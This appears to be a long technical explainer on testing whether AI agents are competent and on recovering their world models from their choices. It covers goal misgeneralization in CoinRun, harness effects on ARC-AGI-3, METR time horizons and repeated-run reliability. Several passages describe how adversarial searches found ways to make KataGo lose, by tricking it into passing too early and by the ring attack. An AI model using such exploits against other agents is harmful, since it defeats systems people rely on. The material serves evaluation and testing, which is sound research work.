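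During training, reaching the coin and reaching the wall always happened together, so no measurement on those levels could have distinguished the two goals. Suppose a tester moves the coin on 100 solvable levels and lets each level continue after the agent touches it. One agent reaches the wall on 90 levels and touches the coin on 40. Another dies in the lava on 60 levels and reaches both the coin and the wall on the other 40. Both agents have a regret of 0.6 for collecting the coin, but for reaching the wall, the first agent's regret is 0.1 and the second's is 0.6. So the first agent is still competent at reaching the wall, but the second has lost its competence at both goals on these levels.

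Real results can be less clear-cut. The original researchers found that even an agent trained only with coins at the wall missed the moved coin less often than their baseline. The coin may have attracted the agent a little. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a 3.63% advantage over a baseline in a similar experiment with 100,000 training levels, and suggests a simpler explanation. An agent that avoids monsters, lava and dead ends gets through more of each level, so it runs into more coins whether or not it is trying to collect them.

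More varied training reduces the problem. When the original researchers placed the coin at random in a larger share of training levels, agents became more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the test levels. A tester should therefore look for features that always occurred together in training and test them separately, because a random sample from the training distribution will never separate them.

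Whether a game counts as a failure can depend on the scoring rules. Before they found the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, so that the game ended while a few stranded enemy stones still prevented KataGo from scoring a large area. This was a loss under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on. Human players would normally remove such stones before counting, and under that convention KataGo's regret could be close to zero in the same games.

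Testers could use cases like these to excuse every failure, because an agent always has zero regret for some goal, such as doing exactly what it did. The tester should list a few alternative goals before the search, then use new levels to check any that seem to explain the failures. Even if one fits well, the premise is still false for the goal the tester originally specified.

### Reading the result of a search

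One verified failure within a set of goals and environments refutes a worst-case premise about that set. Verifying a failure means showing that another policy can succeed under the same conditions, that the agent fails again on new runs, and that the agent received the goal in a form it could read.

Average regret may still be low, as it was for the robot that failed only one job in a hundred. Even finding many failures doesn't show that they are common, because the search was designed to find them. The tester should estimate average regret from a separate random sample and never mix the two sets of results.

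A verified failure also doesn't show that the agent lacks a world model. KataGo's search applies the exact rules of Go, so it always computes the correct board after a move. It predicts this opponent badly because it assumes that the opponent plays as KataGo would, but the more basic error is in how KataGo's network evaluates rings. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin can still time its jumps. In an extreme case, a robot could misread every diagnostic goal by swapping "at most 25 successes" with "more than 25". Its regret would be close to 1 on many of the goals, yet a tester who noticed the swap could recover the bolt's probability from its choices as precisely as from a perfect robot's. In the earlier decision table, the failure puts the agent in the row where the premise is not met, and the tester still needs to look for the model separately.

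When a search finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. The tester should report how much computing power the search used, how many starting points it tried, and whether it kept adapting to the agent under test. Like a probe, a search also needs a positive control, which here means a known failure that it should be able to find. If a method can't find the ring attack in the undefended KataGo of 2022, then finding nothing in a later version provides little reassurance.

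After a failure, a tester may reasonably narrow the premise, perhaps by excluding machines with a certain fault. The narrower premise needs its own search, with new attacks, because the first search may have stopped at the easiest failure to find. For example, Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick by adding a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, but the next one they trained found the ring.

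## Competence tests for language-model agents

KataGo at 32 visits per move and KataGo at 4,096 visits share a network but are different agents with different regret. Language-model agents depend much more on software outside the network. On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called a harness or scaffold, describes a situation to it, carries out the action it writes and returns the result. Anyone measuring the agent's regret has to decide how much of the harness to count as part of the policy.

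### One model, several agents

A language-model agent's policy includes the network's weights, the standing instructions in its prompt, the sampling settings, the tools it can call, and the harness's rules for keeping or discarding earlier text. Changing any of these can change the agent's choices, so a competence premise applies to the whole combination.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how large the effect can be. GPT-6 Astra is a language model, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before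 it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter's best result shows that an average score of 99.9% is achievable on these games, so even at its best setting, the Standard agent misses at least 1 − 62.7/99.9, or 37%, of the best achievable score. If 100% is the maximum, the best adapter agent misses at most 0.1%. A claim that "Astra" meets a limit of δ = 0.1 would be meaningless unless it specified the harness. The effort setting also matters, but more reasoning does not always raise the score. The Standard agent scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

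Treating the Standard harness as part of the environment would probably make little difference to the regret. The best possible policy would then have to work under the same memory limit, which could lower the optimum and shrink the regret. But ARC Prize states that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, so an agent that took good enough notes could presumably do about as well as the adapter agent.

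As in XLand, these shortfalls are measured in points, which depend on speed as well as success. Points are also a poor guide to the optimal number of actions, because they are scored against the median person who completed each level. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than that person on average. The games also hide their goals, whereas the theorems assume that the agent receives its goal explicitly.

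Readers can credit a model with gains that came from its harness if they compare scores obtained with different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when researchers let it retain its reasoning and condense its conversations.

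The choice of policy also determines where to look for the predicted structure. Astra's notes recorded the positions of objects and the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote game-state models and search algorithms. For a maze with guards, these included a model of the guards' patrols and a script that compared predictions with observations. This agent had an explicit world model and search process, but both were in files outside the network, so a probe of the network's activations might find neither. If the tester wants to know what the network contains, the competence test should also run without the code tool.

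### Task length and goal depth

A premise also needs a goal depth, but published results for language models more often give the time a task takes a human. The research organisation METR introduced the best-known measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one.

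METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

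A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026, it estimated 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A correction the following month reduced the 50% figure to about 12 hours. By May, METR could give only a lower limit of 16 hours for the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used.

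METR has since extended the tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its next results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

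None of these figures measures goal depth. Finding one clause in a long contract might take a person all afternoon but is a single sub-goal, while entering twelve commands in the right order takes a minute and has a depth of twelve. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could work on them in parallel. As a goal in temporal logic, solving them in order has a depth of at least 1,000. Diagnostic goals get their depth from this kind of repetition.

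The time a task takes people doesn't determine its difficulty for an AI system either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems was almost flat across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For the same reason, a small improvement in an agent could greatly change a horizon in the flat region, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes.

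The human times are another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

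### What a time horizon implies about regret

An agent's regret never exceeds its failure rate, so if the curve fits well, average regret is at most 0.5 on tasks at the 50% horizon and at most 0.2 on tasks at the 80% horizon. The 80% figure is therefore more useful for a competence premise. Stricter limits on regret shorten the horizon quickly. If GPT-5's two horizons lie on one logistic curve, its success rate reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. That extrapolation is rough, particularly given Fithian's result. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones.

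The average also hides total failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a human expert completed a task that the agent always fails, the agent's regret on that task is probably close to 1. Six failed runs on a single task are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. But bad luck couldn't plausibly explain consistent failure on a third of the tasks, so GPT-5 almost certainly violates any reasonably strict limit on worst-case regret over this set.

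A horizon also depends on the kind of task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and rarely punish mistakes, as METR had acknowledged. The rarity of punished mistakes helps in testing the theorems, because tasks where an agent can undo its mistakes come closer to the condition that every state is reachable from every other, but it makes the results a poor guide to work where mistakes are permanent.

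OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that in October agents succeeded without help on 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models, though these kinds of work may also differ in length. The 50% horizon on these tasks was therefore probably under four hours, compared with about 12 hours for a model from February on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. The human times for the two sets of tasks come from different procedures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a tester can't assume that a success rate on one set holds for the other.

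### Predicting what an agent could achieve with its own skills

Most of these tasks have no calculable optimum. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) use a different reference, which is how well the model would do if it made full use of the skills it shows on smaller tasks. They define goal-directedness as

(R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the agent's average return, R₀ is the return from acting at random, and R_c is the highest return achievable with the agent's skills. A value of 1 means that the agent uses its skills fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

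The tasks use three to five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In tasks that require the agent to measure the blocks, each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The agent is told that measurements are noisy and that repeating them helps.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible two-block tower | Estimating one block's height |
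| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Find such an arrangement and build it, despite random changes to its actions and irrelevant text | The same three skills, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

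For the tower task, Everitt and colleagues asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations. Each simulation took a set of blocks, added a recorded error to each block's true height, and chose the two blocks that appeared tallest. R_c is the average true height of the resulting two-block towers.

With five blocks, the tallest possible tower averages 17.5 cm and a random one averages 15 cm. Suppose we would expect a model's towers to average 17 cm given its measuring errors, but they average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. Its regret, measured as a share of the best possible height, is 1 − 16/17.5, or about 0.09. This regret looks small only because random building has a regret of just 0.14.

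The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, all of them now well behind the best available. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, which is taller than any block could be.

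Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but these two scored very high on goal-directedness there because they performed about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task. Conversation length did not explain the drop in measuring performance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

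A fully goal-directed model can still fail a competence premise. If a model measures blocks so badly that the tower height predicted from its skills is only 15.5 cm, and it builds towers of that height, its goal-directedness is 1 even though it does barely better than random building. The premise compares the model with the best possible policy, which would keep measuring until it was nearly certain which blocks were tallest.

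The predicted return can still serve as a lower bound on the optimum, as a trained specialist's score can. A tester could turn the prediction into a working agent by asking the model about each block in a separate conversation and having a short program choose the two tallest. If this agent beat the original, the difference in their returns would be regret that the model had the skill to avoid.

The prediction can be wrong in either direction. A model that also makes little effort on the small tasks will appear less skilled than it is, so its goal-directedness will look too high. Its goal-directedness will look too low if the model doesn't see how to combine the skills, although, judging from the logs, models nearly always saw how to do this. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. A test of regret would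 have to count those runs as failures.

### Repeated runs and changed wording

An agent may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on one task, their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. It equals 1 when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

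Consistency and low worst-case regret are different properties. Suppose that 10 tasks are all solvable, and an agent always solves eight and never solves the other two. Its consistency and worst-case regret are both 1. A second agent that solves every task 80% of the time has a consistency of 0.36 and a worst-case regret of 0.2. Only the second agent could meet a premise with δ = 0.2, though a business might prefer the first because it is predictable. Estimating consistency from five runs also overstates it, because small samples often agree by chance. The second agent's expected measurement is about 0.49, compared with its true value of 0.36.

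Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, despite large gains in accuracy.

The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero where they could, so that the model would always choose its most probable continuation. Results still varied, because rounding errors and the way shared servers schedule work can change the calculation slightly. A tester therefore can't make a commercial model satisfy the deterministic-policy condition just by switching off sampling, and Cifuentes's version for stochastic policies is the safer choice.

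The tests also included five rewordings of each task, changes to the format of tools and data, and a 20% chance of injected faults. Most models handled the faults and format changes well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied a good deal. Sensitivity is measured as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, and this ratio can miss failures. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 in the original wording and tasks 3 to 10 in the new wording, the ratio is 1 even though rewording changed the result on four tasks.

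A survey, *AI Agent Systems* (2026), gives a stricter formula that takes the worst result on each task across all its variants and then averages over tasks. An agent that fails one of five wordings of every task has an average success rate of 80% but a worst-case rate of zero. If the tester runs each wording only once, a failure may be due to chance rather than the wording. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every wording would succeed on all five only 59% of the time. The tester should estimate a success rate for each wording and then rerun the worst ones.

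Whether the premise should cover rewordings of a goal depends on the claim. In the theorems a goal is a formula, so two sentences with the same meaning express the same goal. A premise about goals "however stated" has to cover every wording in the test, while a narrower premise can cover only one. Whether the premise should cover different levels of encouragement also depends on the claim. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in some runs and that its answer didn't matter in others. Its towers improved with the encouragement and worsened with the discouragement.

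Changes to the environment that shouldn't affect performance can reveal as much as changes to the instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, mazes drawn in text. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to performance, but adding a useless key did. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% in identical mazes without it. A perfect agent would always succeed, because every maze was solvable and every move had a predictable result, so the agent's regret was about 0.29 with the key and 0.25 without.

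An agent that handles a customer correctly can appear to have a regret of 1 if the benchmark's answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

### A text environment with a known optimum

A program can compute the optimum in the mazes of Arghal and colleagues, but the mazes have no chance outcomes for an agent to bet on. A simple imaginary device would provide them. It shows one of four lights and has three levers. Pulling a lever changes the light according to fixed probabilities, each between 0.1 and 0.7, which the tester draws at random and keeps secret. A dial sets the light to any colour with certainty, so the agent can reach every state from every other. The lights should have invented names so the model can't rely on what it has read about real devices.

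The model needs some way to learn the probabilities. If the tester wrote them in the prompt, the tester would have supplied the transition model, and finding it in the agent would be no surprise. The prompt can instead contain a log of 200 past pulls for each combination of light and lever, or 2,400 lines in all. A typical goal would then read:

> First press the left or the right button. Then pull lever B twenty times, each time starting from the blue light. If you pressed left, you succeed if at most 10 of those pulls turn the light green. If you pressed right, you succeed if more than 10 do.

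Suppose the true probability is 0.6. By the binomial distribution, pressing right wins 75.5% of the time and pressing left wins 24.5%. Pressing left has a regret of 0.68, and tossing a coin has a regret of 0.34. The log is long enough that it would favour the wrong button only about 1.5% of the time. The goal needs at most 41 moves, so a limit of 100 doesn't affect the optimum. The messages should show the number of pulls and successes so far, so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's ability to count.

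Testing 48 transition probabilities at 20 useful thresholds each requires 960 goals. At a regret of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound allows an error of about 0.22 for this transition. With 50 pulls per goal, the allowed error falls to about 0.12 and the number of goals rises to 2,400. Longer goals add almost no work to recording the first button press, but complete runs take more work.

The tester has to run the agent repeatedly to estimate the probability of each press, because the model's probabilities from a single run don't show how its choice varies between runs. Arghal and colleagues observed that once a model has finished reasoning, it assigns a probability close to 1 to its chosen action, even if it would choose differently on another run. If the agent presses the better button in all of 30 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its chance of pressing the wrong one is below 0.1, and so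 that regret from wrong presses is also below 0.1. To have the same confidence about all 960 goals at once, the tester needs 94 runs per goal, or about 90,000 short runs in total. Complete runs on a random sample of goals would show how often the agent chooses well but then fails to carry out the plan.

Every run should start from a fresh copy of the same conversation, with the model version, prompt, settings and harness fixed. The tester should swap the buttons at random, present the two alternatives in both orders, and switch between equivalent phrases such as "at most 10" and "fewer than 11". In a separate conversation, the tester can check whether the model misreads the goal, for example by asking whether someone who pressed left and got 12 green lights has succeeded.

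The method of Everitt and colleagues can then help explain any remaining regret. The tester separately measures how accurately the model estimates a probability from the log and how well it chooses a button when told the probability. Suppose the tester predicts from these skills that the model will press the better button 76% of the time on the goal above, but it does so only 60% of the time. Its regret is 0.27, of which 0.16 comes from limited skill and 0.11 from not using the skill it has. Its goal-directedness is about 0.38.

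If the agent can run code, it can tabulate the log and calculate the better bet exactly. It might then have almost no regret, with the transition model stored in a table that its program created. The tester should report regret separately with and without code execution, and look for a model inside the network only when the agent can't run code.

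## Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices

A tester can also use the threshold goals that measure an agent's regret to work out a transition model from the agent's first actions. Richens and colleagues give two algorithms for this, each of which estimates one transition probability at a time. Both need only the policy as input, so they work on networks whose weights are private.

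### Finding the switching point

Algorithm 1 estimates the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For the maintenance robot, that could be the chance that turning a stuck bolt loosens it. The tester does the following:

1. Fix the number of attempts, n, and start with k = 0.
2. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can press the green button and then loosen the bolt at most k times in n attempts, or press the red button and then loosen it more than k times.
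3. Record which button the policy presses. The robot doesn't have to do anything else.
4. If it pressed red, raise k by one and ask again. If it pressed green, stop and call this value k*.
5. Estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/n.

When k is low, the bet on "more than k" is more likely to win, so a competent robot presses red. Green becomes more attractive as k increases. An optimal robot switches to green when k reaches the median number of successes, which is within one of n times the true probability. Dividing the value of k at which it switches by n therefore gives roughly the true probability.

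Suppose the bolt loosens 30% of the time and n = 10. The binomial distribution gives the chances on each side:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better button | Regret from pressing the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Red | 0.97 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Red | 0.82 |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Red | 0.38 |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Green | 0.46 |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Green | 0.82 |

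An optimal robot switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 0.25. A robot with a regret of up to 0.4 may press green as early as k = 2, which gives an estimate of 0.15. It can't wait until k = 4, because pressing red at k = 3 has a regret of 0.46.

The formula makes the estimate for the optimal robot slightly too low. With ten attempts, an optimal robot switches at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, and the estimate of 0.25 is just outside that range. Subtracting the ½ makes estimates too low by about 1/(2n) on average, which is noticeable at n = 10 and negligible at n = 500. Richens and colleagues use k*/n, which gives 0.3 here, in the part of the proof that covers every level of regret. A tester can report the whole range instead of choosing between the formulas. For example, if a robot with a regret of up to 0.4 switches at 2, the probability is between about 0.13 and 0.30.

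The published pseudocode starts at k = 1, although the proof starts at k = 0. Starting at 1 would give even an impossible transition an estimate of 0.05 when n = 10. If 15 of an action's 20 candidate next states were impossible, their estimates alone would add up to 0.75. It is better to start at k = 0 and record a probability of zero if the robot presses green there.

Algorithm 1 is also fragile because it stops at the first green. A single stray press at k = 1 would reduce the estimate for the 30% bolt to 0.05. The tester could instead test every threshold and count the reds. For a robot that switches only once, the count equals k*, and one stray press changes it by one. A full sweep also reveals some mistakes even if the tester doesn't know the true probability. A robot that presses green at k = 3 and red at k = 4 must have made at least one wrong choice, because raising k can only make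 green more likely to succeed.

### Runs instead of counts

With ten attempts, each goal in Algorithm 1 combines 1,024 sequences of successes and failures, while each goal in Algorithm 2 combines only two. In Algorithm 2, the robot first bets on a single success or a single failure, which shows whether the probability of success is above or below one half. If it bets on failure, it then chooses between n failures in a row and k successes in a row, with k rising from 1. If it bets on success, it chooses between n successes in a row and k failures in a row, again with k rising from 1.

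For the same bolt, ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.028. Two successes in a row have a probability of 0.09, and three have a probability of 0.027. An optimal robot therefore bets on the successes at k = 1 and k = 2, then switches to the failures at k = 3. The estimate is the value of p that solves

p^(k* − ½) = (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is about 0.28.

Richens and colleagues say that Algorithm 2 has weaker error bounds than Algorithm 1 but is much simpler to implement. Cifuentes later proved his (log N)/N rate for very similar goals.

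Lu and colleagues use a third kind of goal, in which the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. An optimal robot with the 30% bolt first prefers the smaller number at r = 3, so the estimate is (3 + ½)/11, or 0.32. This formula always gives the midpoint of the range of probabilities consistent with an optimal agent's switch. But neighbouring counts are often almost equally likely, so choosing the less likely one barely lowers the agent's chance of success. A robot with a regret of up to 0.4 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving estimates from 0.23 to 0.41.

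### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tried Algorithm 2 in their randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents for each of 11 amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and ran the algorithm on every agent at maximum goal depths from 10 to 600. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities for some of these settings.

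| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of about 100, deeper goals hardly reduce the error, probably because the remaining error comes from what the agents learned. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each combination about 100 times. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.2, its observed frequency in 100 trials is off by about 0.032 on average, almost the same as the error at depth 600. With 2,000 steps, the observed frequency is off by about 0.070 on average, and the error at depth 600 is 0.072. Deep goals therefore probably recovered almost exactly what the agents had learned.

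It is less clear how impressive these errors are, because that depends on which transitions the published means cover. Their close match with sampling error suggests that they cover only the transitions that can occur. On those, a model that set every probability to zero would have a mean error of at least 0.2, and every agent did better. But the paper describes the mean as covering every combination of state, action and next state, and at least three quarters of those are impossible. Over all combinations, the all-zero model would have a mean error of 0.05, which only the more experienced agents beat.

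All the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the accuracy of the recovered models. The algorithm still worked because a slightly wrong belief can leave an agent with little chance of achieving a goal made of long runs, yet have only a small effect on the recovered probability. For example, if an agent mistakes a 60% bolt for a 50% one, the recovered probability changes only from about 0.6 to about 0.5.

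Richens and colleagues also compared agents by the greatest depth at which their average regret stayed within 0.04. The mean error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem's worst-case bound does. This is encouraging, but more experience improved both depth and error, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of competence from that of experience.

The main limitation is that the agents were model-based. Each one built an explicit transition model from its experience and planned with it. When it chose between n successes and m failures, it compared pⁿ with (1 − p)ᵐ, using its stored value of p. Algorithm 2 had no access to the stored model, so its success shows that first actions can reveal a model that is known to exist. The experiment is therefore a good positive control, but it does not show that a network trained without a built-in model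 would form one.

The later experiments by Lu and colleagues have the same limitation. Their ten agents planned with a model built from 4,000 random steps and assumed that all next states were equally likely where they had no experience. In the 625-cell maze, a shortest-path search used a similar model. The maze experiment did add a useful check. When the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their accuracy filter, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the filter, the agent often got stuck in loops. The recovered values therefore helped predict success on tasks other than the diagnostic goals, although the filter relied on the true probabilities.

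### The number of queries

The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, so trying every threshold for each one would take 2,000n queries. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search needs far fewer. The tester starts with a threshold in the middle, moves to the upper half if the robot presses red and the lower half if it presses green, and repeats. With 50 attempts there are 51 possible switching points, so six queries are enough for each probability.

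| Attempts per goal | Queries at every threshold | Queries with binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 18,000 |

The search ends with two neighbouring thresholds, where the robot pressed red at the lower and green at the higher. The proof requires only this pair, so the error bound still holds for an agent that meets the premise. For other agents, an early mistake sends the search into the wrong half, and no later query can correct it. The tester still needs the robot's choices at the other thresholds to measure its regret, so the search reduces the number of queries only for recovering the model.

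Sparse environments require even fewer queries. With 50 attempts, the tester can first ask about k = 0 for all 2,000 transitions. At most 500 of them are possible, and each of these needs up to six more queries, for a total of about 5,000. However, any transition with a probability below about 1.4% will look impossible.

Larger environments soon require many queries again. The 625-cell maze has nearly two million combinations of cell, action and next cell, so a binary search with 50 attempts would take almost 12 million queries. If the tester assumes that every move ends in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, the number of queries falls to about 94,000. But then the tester has supplied a good part of the transition model and recovers only the rest from the agent's choices.

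For a simulated agent with a small network, even millions of queries may be practical, because each needs only one action and no run in the environment. A language-model agent needs repeated runs of each query. In the imaginary lever device with its 48 probabilities, a binary search over goals of 20 pulls needs five queries per probability. At 30 runs per query, the search takes 7,200 runs, while testing all 960 goals would take 28,800.

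### Obstacles in larger networks

Neither algorithm works on a network that has no input for goals. Continuous states, such as a robot arm's angles, have to be rounded first. If the chance of success varies among angles that round to the same state, there is no single probability to recover.

Unfamiliar goals are probably the most dangerous case, because the algorithm produces a number however little the network has understood. Suppose a network's choice at every threshold is effectively a coin toss. Half of the searches stop at k = 0 and most of the others stop soon after, so nearly all the estimates are low. With n = 50 in the 20-state environment, where most transition probabilities are zero, the model recovered from these random choices would have a mean error of only about 0.06 over all 2,000 transitions.

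Two easy controls would expose this. The tester can swap the buttons, so that red goes with "at most k". A network that always presses green would then produce estimates near 0 in one version and near 1 in the other. The tester can also run the algorithm on an untrained copy of the network to measure what accuracy to expect from no knowledge.

Agents trained on temporal-logic goals look like better test subjects. Richens and colleagues list several that can attempt formulas they have not trained on, including DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025). They say that such agents match their setting precisely, and suggest using Algorithm 1 on them in future work. These agents already take formulas as goals, so the tester would not have to invent a way to pose the choice. The missing test would be to recover accurate probabilities from one that also learned without a built-in model.

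An agent may accept a formula but still do poorly on it, and a formula that joins 1,024 sequences may be very unlike the ones in training. Algorithm 2's goals are shorter, but if training rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, it might choose three successes over ten failures partly because three attempts take less time. Suppose each attempt takes two steps and the agent values success 5% less for every step of delay. With the 30% bolt, it would switch at k = 4 instead of k = 3, and the estimate would rise from about 0.28 to about 0.33. This bias matters less for Algorithm 1, because both of its branches require the same number of attempts.

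### Evidence from model-free agents

Nobody appears to have published a test of Algorithm 1 or 2 on a model-free agent. The closest work is *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026, with Richens as a co-author), which studies agents that learn Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state while pursuing a given goal, with later rewards counting for less.

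The Bellman equation links Q-values to transition probabilities. The value of an action should equal the average value of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities, where a state's value includes any reward for reaching it. Suppose a robot assigns a value of 10 to a loosened bolt, 4 to a stuck bolt, and 5.8 to turning the bolt. If p is the probability that the bolt loosens, then 10p + 4(1 − p) = 5.8, so p = 0.3.

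Each goal supplies one such equation. When an action can lead at random to any of 20 next states, many models are consistent with the Q-values for one goal, so the tester generally needs 20 goals. When the result is predictable, one goal can be enough, because the tester only has to find the next state whose value matches. This fails if two states have the same value, as when two cells in a maze are equally far from the exit. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transition model and adjusts it until it agrees with the agent's Q-values as closely as possible.

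In a grid world of four connected rooms, P-learning recovered the transition model almost perfectly from one goal when moves were predictable, from four when wind could push the agent, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. Another test used agents that control a simulated arm and had trained on only four goals, all about the arm's position. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal at reaching particular angular velocities, although the original agent had never trained on velocity goals. Across agents, the rank correlation between performance and the accuracy of the recovered model was 0.98.

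This is much better evidence that training without a built-in predictor can produce an accurate model than the 20-state experiment was. But it doesn't replicate Algorithm 1 or 2, because Letcher and colleagues read the agent's Q-values rather than its choices. A Q-value carries far more information than a choice between two buttons, and many networks have no Q-values.

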